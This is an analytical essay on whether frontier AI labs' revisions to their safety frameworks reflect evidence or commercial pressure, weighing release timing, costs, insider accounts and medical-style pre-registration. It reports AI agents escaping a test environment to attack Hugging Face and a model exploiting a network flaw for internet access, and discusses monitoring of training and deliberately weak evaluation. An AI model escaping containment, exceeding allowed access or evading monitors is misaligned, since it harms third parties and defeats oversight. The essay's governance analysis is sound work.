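A company that says it would be more careful if its rivals were should want rules that make them careful. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for it, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult. Anthropic's Roadmap includes a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning rules that get stricter as risks grow. Publishing a proposal is a start, but supporting a bill that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else would be much stronger evidence that it wants such rules.

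A company's public call for the whole industry to slow down is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because making one commits the company to little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 companies that sincerely want a joint slowdown would call for one, and so would 50 of every 100 that only want an excuse for their own retreat. An observer who was 50% confident that a company was sincere would then be only 62% confident after hearing its call. If 50 of every 100 sincere companies and 10 of every 100 others would back a specific law with outside inspections, a company's support for such a law would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 83%.

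The terms of a proposed slowdown matter more than which company proposes it. The leading company may seem to be offering to give up its advantage, since a laggard gains time to catch up from any halt. But a slowdown that freezes everyone in place also protects the leader's position. A company gives up something for its stated goal when it accepts inspectors before its rivals do, or supports limits that would delay its own next model.

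The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Because every signatory is held to the same standard, the Code undercuts part of the excuse that restraint only helps competitors. A company that blames a lack of common rules for relaxing its safeguards should defend and strengthen the ones that exist. If it lobbies to weaken them, there is good reason to doubt that rivals were ever the main obstacle.

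## What do timing, cost and insider accounts add?

A company writes the rationale for its own revision, but it has less control over when the change falls relative to its products, what the change costs, and what its employees tell outsiders. Critics of the disputed revisions have often pointed to the timing.

### Revisions close to a release

The table sets some of these changes against the same company's next major model.

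| Change | Date | Next major model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic relaxes its testing schedule | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October | 7 days |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define tests in advance | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 52 days |
| OpenAI drops persuasion | 15 April 2025 | o3, 16 April | 1 day |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 8 days |
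| Google DeepMind rewrites its thresholds | 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 57 days |
| OpenAI reads a cyber rule narrowly, without editing it | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | 0 days |
| OpenAI tightens monitoring and security | 18 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 16 days |

Four of the seven revisions came within eight days of a release. The list isn't a fair sample, though, because people are more likely to notice and dispute a revision that comes just before a release. The last change was a tightening, so loosening revisions aren't the only ones made near releases.

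The gaps depend on which models count as major. Counting Gemini Robotics 1.5, which Google released on 25 September 2025, would cut Google's gap from 57 days to three. Anthropic's biggest weakening, the removal of its pause commitment, isn't in the table because it came 19 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who looked only for revisions shortly before a launch would have missed it.

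### How often chance would produce the same gap

If a company releases a model every T days and revises its framework on a random date, the probability that the revision falls within the w days before a release is w/T, where w ≤ T. Real releases are unevenly spaced, so the table below uses a direct count of days.

| Company and period | Average time between releases | Chance of falling within 1 day before a release | Within 8 days | Within 30 days |
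|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | 106 days | 1% | 8% | 28% |
| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | 45 days | 2% | 18% | 55% |
| OpenAI, December 2024 to April 2025 | 33 days | 3% | 20% | 67% |

The OpenAI row covers o1 (5 December), o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3. The formula would give 30/33, or 91%, for the 30-day window. The true figure is lower because two of the gaps between releases were shorter than 30 days, so those windows overlap.

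A revision in the month before an OpenAI release is therefore hardly a clue, since two in three randomly chosen dates would also fall in the month before one. An eight-day gap between revision and release was fairly unusual for Anthropic in May 2025, but it would have been more than twice as likely at the release pace the company reached later that year.

The likelihood ratios also depend on how often companies under pressure time their revisions to a release. Suppose a quarter of them do, and the rest revise on random dates. In the first Anthropic period, 31% of revisions made under pressure would fall within eight days before a release, compared with 8% of those made on evidence, a ratio of about 4. At the later pace the ratio would be about 2, and with a 30-day window it would be 1.2.

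Those ratios assume that companies with good evidence ignore their release dates when revising a framework, which is unlikely. A new model brings new test results, and the staff applying the framework to it are likely to find rules that no longer make sense. A company also has to publish a new rule before it can report that a model complies with it. If evidence-driven revisions wait for a release half as often as pressure-driven ones, the ratio of 4 drops to 1.6. An observer who started at a 50% probability that pressure drove the revision would then move to 62% rather than 80%.

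The observer should also decide how short a gap counts as close before looking at the dates. An observer who first measures a one-day gap and then asks how often gaps that short occur will find almost any near coincidence suspicious.

Some evidence supports the innocent explanation for OpenAI's revision. OpenAI (2025) announced on 7 February 2025 that it was revising its framework and planned to publish the new version later that year, so it didn't start the rewrite in the week of o3's release. But it had already previewed o3 in December 2024, so it could have written the whole revision with that model in mind.

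### Did the release need the change?

A more useful test is whether the company could have released the next model under the old rule. OpenAI probably could have released o3, because the beta framework allowed the release of models rated Medium, and its deep research tool, which ran on an early version of o3, had received that rating for persuasion in February. Dropping the persuasion category may have saved some testing, but there is no sign that the launch depended on it.

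Anthropic's change in May 2025 affected its next model more directly. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards must stop. If its defences couldn't yet stop such people, the old wording would have been an obstacle to the launch. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether they could.

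OpenAI explained its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex in the safety report for that same model. Its framework called for extra safeguards at the High level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI was treating the model as High. OpenAI wrote in the report that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI rejected the watchdog's reading but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", and said that proxy tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in the model.

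OpenAI may have meant this all along, but by settling the ambiguity in its own favour on launch day, it gave outsiders no chance to object first. The base rate of such overlaps doesn't excuse this one, because it wasn't a coincidence. OpenAI had published the framework almost ten months earlier and could have clarified the rule at any point.

### What OpenAI paid in 2026

OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 went in the opposite direction and cost it money. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra was not involved in the July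 attack.

A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI kept this definition as Astra approached the threshold. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had met it.

The company described what it had changed in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August:

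- It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards.
- It cut off many training and testing jobs from the internet, and left a significant number of Astra jobs paused until they met the new requirements.
- It began monitoring all such training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert, they are expected to pause the activity.

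OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) overstates this by describing it as a fifth of the machine. If monitored work took up 30% of a company's computing, the monitoring would use 6% of the total.

OpenAI also faced delays in the autumn. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in the company's network settings to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that its new requirements slow releases.

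### Why a costly change is better evidence

Suppose a company weighs money against the harm it expects to cause, and counts both in dollars. If loosening a rule saves $50 million, the company will loosen it whether it expects no extra harm or $49 million of it, so outsiders learn little about what it believes. If tightening a rule costs $50 million, the company will do it only if it expects to prevent at least that much harm, so outsiders can infer a minimum for its estimate of the danger.

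If tightening has other benefits for the company, it can be worthwhile with less prevented harm. If the change also spares the company $40 million in lawsuits and lost customers, it needs to expect only $10 million of prevented harm. OpenAI had benefits of this kind. The attack was public, and a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company about it on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI published its posts of 7 and 18 August after that letter, but it says it had cut off the riskiest jobs immediately after the incident.

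Business interests alone could also explain some of the measures. Any firm whose systems had just attacked another company would isolate them, and few customers want an agent that ignores its limits. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have protected OpenAI's reputation as well as the public. The 11-day halt is harder to explain this way, since OpenAI stopped its most capable models in general after one of them got limited internet access. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the September pause had hurt the company competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They were arguing for common industry standards at the time, and showing that OpenAI had already made sacrifices helps that argument.

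Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relies on TechCrunch. A voluntary delay would be stronger evidence of real concern than one made under pressure. But outsiders would need to know that the company was otherwise ready to start, because a lab short of chips or data can describe an unavoidable delay as caution.

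### Was the danger new to OpenAI?

OpenAI's tightening comes closer to a justified reassessment than any of the loosenings. The company named an incident that the victim could confirm, said what it had concluded, and bore the cost of the change. The main challenge to this reading is the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered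 the public* (2026). No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said instead that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The state and the company therefore agree that the old practice was too lax but disagree about whether OpenAI should have known. Either way, OpenAI discovered the problem only when it caused a disaster.

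### The framework that OpenAI promised

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and release. As of the start of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published the new version. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May is a separate document that predates the attack and explains how the company's practices fit the laws in California and Europe.

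OpenAI's publications since August suggest stricter rules for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. By November, it described safety cases as a process it had introduced and said a safety review was required to move from one stage to the next.

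The 2025 framework dealt mainly with what happens when a model is ready for release, so rules for training would fill a gap, but the rewrite could still loosen other parts. Anyone comparing the versions should check what happens to OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, which Astra is the first model to test. They should also check the role of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and safeguards under the existing framework. In the November post, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. A blog post doesn't amend the framework, but using that phrase in the new text would count as a weakening under Zhu's codebook.

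OpenAI has tightened its practice but has not yet published the rewrite of its policy. It has described a monitoring rule only in a post, so it could drop that rule without revising the policy.

### Days to test instead of months

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI revised its framework, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the tests, that the company had cut safety testing time for its staff and outside groups from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

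OpenAI largely confirmed the basic fact in its new framework, writing that more frequent releases required tests it could run at scale. The dispute is over whether quick automated tests catch as much as slow ones. They may, since a computer can run overnight what once took people weeks.

The GPT-4 tester's recollection suggests a way to check whether shorter tests miss problems. Suppose a six-month test of an old model found ten serious problems, six in the first week and four after the second month. OpenAI could run its new week-long tests on the same model and count how many of the ten they find. Finding all ten would mean the company had lost nothing by saving time, while finding only six would mean it had shortened its tests at the expense of safety. OpenAI has the old models and results, so it could do this at little cost.

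The newspaper's report is good evidence that staff felt rushed before the framework changed, and it should raise an observer's initial estimate of how likely it is that commercial pressure played a role. But it doesn't connect that pressure to any particular edit, such as the removal of persuasion from the framework.

### The preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The team had assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company called this streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

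OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin, who had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, noted that the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate risks.

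Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "disbanded", but it matters more whether anyone still looks at all the risks together. Constantin thinks no single team now does, while OpenAI implies in its reply that Jain does. Outsiders could check whether reports on later models take longer to appear, or stop discussing risks that cross categories, such as an autonomous model with strong hacking skills. The reorganisation is weak evidence that OpenAI was giving up on safety, because it came only weeks before the company's expensive new monitoring. But a company can spend more on a problem and still organise the work badly.

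A reorganisation doesn't show up in a framework's text, and reporters learned of this one from people who knew how the company worked. Insider accounts are most valuable for showing who does the work and how much time they get.

### People who leave

Employees who resign can speak more freely. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic, a competitor. His criticism may still be right, but a reader might reasonably give it a little less weight than the same criticism from someone with no stake in a rival.

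Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI a month before Leike because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back such shares. The reasoning about costly changes also applies to people, since someone who expects to lose most of their wealth by speaking probably believes what they are saying.

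A sincere insider can still be mistaken, or know only one part of the company. A company with thousands of employees will have some who think it moves too fast, whatever it does, and satisfied employees rarely contact reporters. The detail in critics' accounts is therefore more informative than the number of critics. "Testers had less than a week" is more useful than "safety comes second" because the company can confirm or deny it.

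On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside assessors access to the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

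Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable. The rule about conversations particularly limits what the reports can reveal about motive. Assessors can establish from a model's records whether it tried to evade its monitors, but they would usually have to talk to the people involved to learn why managers changed a rule, and OpenAI controls whether those conversations become public.

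California's lawsuit could get around that limit. If the case goes far enough, the state will be able to demand internal messages and question staff under oath. Messages managers wrote at the time are much better evidence of motive than what people remember later. But the suit is about the Hugging Face attack, so the state may never obtain the messages in which OpenAI's managers decided what to take out of the framework in April 2025.

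## Would setting the conditions for change in advance help?

Outsiders have had to judge the disputed revisions by the reasons companies gave at the time or later. A developer could make this much easier by publishing in advance what evidence would lead it to change a rule. Researchers call this pre-registration, and medicine has used it for decades.

### What medicine learned

A drug trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. Researchers pick one or a few as the primary outcome, by which they will judge the drug. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of improving by luck. At least one would improve in 64% of such trials, and researchers who chose their primary outcome after seeing the results could report each of those trials as a success. If they had to record their choice in a public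 register before the trial began, any reader could see if they later changed it.

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials*, measured how common switching was by comparing the plans of trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995 with the articles later published. Of the 82 trials with a defined primary outcome, 51 (62%) had changed, added or dropped one, and none of the articles mentioned the change. When asked whether they had left any outcomes out of their articles, 42 of the 49 researchers who answered said no, although the documents showed that they had.

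The switches favoured statistically significant results in 16 of the 51 trials and non-significant ones in 14. In the rest, the direction was mixed or unclear. Chan and colleagues note that a switch can be legitimate, for instance when new evidence discredits the original measure. As with a weakened safety commitment, readers can't infer the motive from the change alone.

They recommended that researchers register trials and publish their plans. Several countries have since made registration a legal duty. In *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford tested how well the system was working by checking every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that let researchers change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change.

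Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the guidelines. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes they had planned and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

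A companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (2019), analysed responses from 20 groups of researchers and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. Some groups argued that readers should trust them, and others pointed to earlier plans that the public couldn't see. One trial had three different sets of planned outcomes, two in registers and one in a separate plan from the same period. AI developers could create the same confusion, because their promises are already spread across frameworks, roadmaps and compliance documents.

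These studies can't show whether registration reduced switching, because they cover different journals and decades. They show that registration reveals switching only if someone checks, and that checking achieves little if nobody has to respond. Checking would be easier for safety frameworks. Zhu found 19 labelled revisions by seven developers, few enough for one small team to examine them all.

### Why a test named in advance counts for more

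Suppose a developer wants to show that a hazard is smaller than feared, and has ten possible tests. Each test has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the hazard is small, and a 20% chance if it is as large as feared.

If a developer names one test beforehand and gets a reassuring result, the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4. An observer who started at even odds would then be 80% confident that the hazard is small. But a developer that runs all ten tests and reports only the best result will almost certainly have something reassuring to report if the hazard is small, and will have it 89% of the time even if the hazard is large. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the observer should move only to 53%. This assumes that the ten tests are unrelated. Real tests overlap, so reporting only the best result distorts the evidence less than this, but still distorts it.

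Advance conditions also help establish whether the company would have made the change with nothing to gain, which is the second half of the definition of a justified reassessment. A company that sets its conditions before it knows which product they will affect can't tailor them to that product. But it can still prefer loose rules in general, so the conditions themselves need scrutiny.

### What a developer would publish

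The developer that raised its biology threshold from a doubling of novices' success to a tripling could have published a plan before its spring trial. The plan would need these parts:

- The evidence for loosening. The developer will raise the threshold if novices using a model that doubles their overall success still can't complete the hardest laboratory step.
- The test and the pass mark. A hundred novices will attempt that step with the model's help, and the developer will count the result as a pass only if none of them succeeds.
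- The evidence for tightening. If five or more succeed, the developer will lower the threshold to a 1.5-fold improvement.
- What happens in between. If one to four succeed, the threshold stays where it is.
- The reviewer. A named outside body will receive the plan before the trial and the full results after it.
- The notice period. The new threshold will take effect 60 days after the developer publishes the results, and will apply only to models whose testing begins after that.

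The last condition would stop a company from applying a new rule to a launch already under way. The rule for in-between results matters just as much, because safety tests often give ambiguous results, as Anthropic found in its biology testing. If the company can decide what an ambiguous result means, the plan will rarely constrain it.

The pass mark also has to account for the size of the trial. Even if none of the hundred novices succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A developer that can't accept a 3% rate needs a larger trial, and should work out the size before starting.

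### A template for persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework without saying what evidence would have justified keeping or removing it. The template below shows what a developer that still tracked persuasion could publish. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to defend its own.

| Part of the plan | What the developer publishes before testing |
|---|---|
| Rule at stake | Persuasion is a tracked category, and the developer won't release a model rated High |
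| Test 1: lasting influence | 9,600 volunteers take part. Half have four conversations in four weeks with a model that argues for a policy, and half chat with it about something non-political. All rate their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 a month after the last conversation |
| Test 2: detection | An outside team runs 40 mock political campaigns and 40 mock scams on the developer's service, with its own staff playing the targets. The monitoring staff don't know when. They must stop each campaign within 1,000 conversations and each scam within 100 |
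| Drop political influence if | The whole 95% confidence interval for the lasting shift is below 2 points, and the monitors stop at least 36 of the 40 campaigns, for two flagship models in a row |
| Drop scams if | The monitors stop at least 36 of the 40 scams, for two flagship models in a row |
| Tighten if | The whole interval is above 4 points, or the monitors stop fewer than 28 of the 40 campaigns or of the 40 scams. The developer then treats the model as High until a new test shows improvement |
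| Any other result | The rule stays. The developer may test again on its next model, and publishes every attempt |
| If a test stops working | The rule stays until the reviewer accepts a replacement that the developer has tried on an older model |
| Reviewer | An outside body that holds the plan and the raw results, and publishes its own conclusion |
| Notice | 60 days, and only for models whose testing begins afterwards |

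The 2-point limit is based on how many people a campaign would have to reach. If each conversation shifts one person's opinion by 2 points, a campaign would have to reach 25 million people, half the electorate, to move the average opinion of 50 million voters by one point. If each conversation shifts opinion by more than 4 points, reaching 12.5 million would be enough. A developer that thinks campaigns could reach half the electorate should set the limit lower.

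The number of volunteers depends on the precision the test needs. If people's ratings typically vary by about 25 points, two groups of 4,800 give a margin of error of about one point. At the rates Hackenburg and colleagues paid, four conversations per volunteer would cost a little over £100,000, not counting replacements for people who drop out. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

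The number of mock operations matters for a similar reason. If the test required stopping at least 36 of 40 campaigns, monitors who catch only 75% of campaigns would pass about 2% of the time. If the developer ran only ten campaigns and required nine catches, the same monitors would pass 24% of the time. Monitors who catch 95% of campaigns would still pass the larger test 95% of the time.

No public result would satisfy this template. OpenAI's finding that the influence of GPT-4o's voice had faded within a week would have counted in favour of dropping the political influence category, but the company published no test of its monitoring. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a 1.9-point effect months after a single conversation. That is just under the limit, but its confidence interval would almost certainly extend above the limit, and nobody knows the effect of repeated conversations. Under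 this plan, the developer would have kept the category or openly announced that it was departing from the plan.

The first test takes at least two months, and by then a newer model may be on sale. Anthropic complained of the same problem with its laboratory trial. The delay is less serious here because the result decides whether a category stays in the framework, and the existing rule protects people in the meantime. The template also has a gap because it measures scams only by whether the developer can catch them. A model that anyone can download and run without monitoring would need a different plan.

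### How far companies already go

An if-then commitment specifies in advance what a company will do if a model reaches a threshold, but a full pre-registered plan would also specify what would show that the threshold is in the wrong place. Stelling and colleagues want each commitment to pair a measurement of how dangerous the model is with one of how well the safeguards work. Developers can't test constantly, so Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting a safety buffer in advance, in computing power or months, and a pass condition that shows a model is still at least that far from the threshold.

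None of these specifies what would change the rules themselves. OpenAI comes closest by promising to review its categories when it learns "significant new information", but it doesn't say what would count.

Anthropic went further in 2023 by promising to define the tests for each safety level in advance, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. Anthropic says it deliberately left the later levels largely undefined until it had a better idea of what they would involve. According to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. The old policy was supposed to specify safeguards two levels ahead, but version 3.0 covers only the next capability level. Anthropic now considers longer-range specification "overly rigid". A company can easily drop a promise to write a rule later, since nobody can say exactly what it has given up.

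From October 2024 the policy also required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that a model released under ASL-3 safeguards was staying within the accepted level of risk. This was close to pre-registration, but it covered how well the safeguards were working, not when Anthropic could rewrite the policy, and it didn't require the company to publish the evidence beforehand.

Version 3.0 instead relies on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which has public goals that outsiders can compare with the results. Anthropic says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, but the Roadmap doesn't specify what the company will do about its models if it misses a goal.

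The policy also provides for outside review of some Risk Reports. Reviewers must know AI safety research well, have an incentive to be candid, and have no major conflicts of interest. When Anthropic published version 3.0, it said its models did not yet require such a review, although it was running pilots. A third party also checks every year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. Medical journals failed to do this kind of routine checking, but it covers only whether Anthropic followed its rules, not whether it had good reason to change them.

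### Proposals from researchers

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a developer should state what results would have changed its conclusion about a model, and whether it recorded this beforehand, either in public or with a credible third party. Their sample wording describes an imaginary developer that names five possible results, such as a 30-point rise in novices' success, and says that any three would move the model to a higher risk tier. The developer gives this list to government institutes in Britain and the United States before testing.

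*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. The companies published all three before the standard existed, and the reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the finding shows how unusual it was to state such conditions rather than that these companies were especially careless.

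The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether the people who built a test published a plan before building it, including what they would claim from the results and how they would select or exclude tasks.

Researchers have also registered a test plan before the release of the model it would judge. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) concerns p-hacking, the habit of trying many analyses until one gives the wanted result. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their data, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds, and said that the first eligible model released afterwards would provide the main test. That was Grok 4.20, and they then repeated the analysis on five later models. A developer could do the same by practising on its old models and then fixing the rules for its next one.

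Safety cases could make advance conditions more precise. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that a developer can make in such a document: that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Each can fail for a different reason. A developer that relies on the second argument should say in advance how many successful attacks on its safeguards would invalidate that argument. If the developer later switches to the third argument, readers will know that the second no longer holds.

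### Objections

The strongest practical objection is that a company has to write its conditions when it knows least. Early thresholds were guesses, and a company that stuck to a bad one might waste effort on harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Medicine has a reasonable solution: researchers can amend a plan if they declare and explain the change. A company could do the same before it sees the results, and write conditions only for its next revision or two. Someone would need to monitor the amendments, since a company could replace its plan whenever it expected unfavorable results. A rule that no amendment applies to a test already under way would prevent most of this.

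A test can also become too easy to distinguish newer models from older ones. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which each question had one right answer, the same as the earlier model o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. A developer that had promised to add safeguards if a new model beat the last one would have had no reason to act on the first result but a clear reason to act on the second. The plan should therefore name the exact version of the test and a score above which a result can't count as a pass, because the test can no longer show that a model is safe.

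A company may also choose easy conditions on purpose. It might register a test that it has already privately passed, or make the conditions for tightening so extreme that no result could meet them. To detect this, the reviewer could score older models against the conditions. If all of them meet the condition for loosening, the test is too easy to be informative. The company could also publish how likely it thinks each result is. If it expects a 95% chance of loosening and a 1% chance of tightening, it should loosen the rule now and explain why, instead of presenting the decision as dependent on a test.

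Fixed triggers can discourage honest measurement, as Anthropic argued about its own old policy. If a shift of 4 points would block a product, the staff running the test have a reason not to make the model as persuasive as they could. They could easily hold back without obviously cheating, because results depend heavily on effort. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which better prompting and tools raised a model's scores as much as making the model considerably larger. The plan should fix the hours, tools and prompting methods in advance, and an outside team should do the prompting. Milder consequences would also reduce the temptation. For example, the first bad result could lead to a second test, and only a repeat would block the release. But a trigger with no serious consequence isn't much of a safeguard, so a company has to accept some risk of weak testing.

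Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate to set conditions in advance. California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so conditions written into the framework could become enforceable there. A company might prefer to put them in a separate post, where they would still help readers but bind the company less.

### Evidence that nobody can publish

Some plans, such as one that names the laboratory step at which novices fail, are too dangerous to publish in full.

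An outside body could partly solve this by reviewing the plan and the results confidentially. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The same tiers would work for a developer's revisions.

| Tier | Who sees the evidence | How it would apply to a higher biology threshold |
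|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The developer publishes the number of novices, the pass mark and the overall result |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary and reasons for what is missing | The reviewer sees which step was hardest, what materials the novices had and the full data |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | The developer may mention the evidence but can't use it to justify the change |

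The third tier of Vishwarupe and colleagues' scheme is the most important. A claim that rests on evidence no outsider can check may appear as background, but it can't support a conclusion that a model is below a threshold. Applied to frameworks, this would mean that a company whose evidence is entirely secret would have to keep its old rule. That would sometimes be the wrong result, because the secret evidence might be good, but otherwise any company could loosen any rule by saying that its reasons are secret.

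The reviewer should receive the plan before the results exist. Otherwise a developer could do what some of the medical researchers did, and point afterwards to an earlier plan that no one can inspect. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed plan, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The reviewer should report whether the plan came first, whether the results met the conditions, what the developer changed along the way, and how much time and access the reviewer had.

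The last item matters because outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. A reviewer given only three days and a summary can verify very little of what the company claims.

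The outside assessors that have signed agreements with OpenAI could do this work if their agreements also required OpenAI, before it runs the tests, to give them its conditions for changing the framework. The public would still have to trust the assessors, who depend on the company for access. OpenAI could reduce that problem by giving the same sealed plan to a government institute, so that two organisations with different interests would have to agree that it had kept to its conditions.
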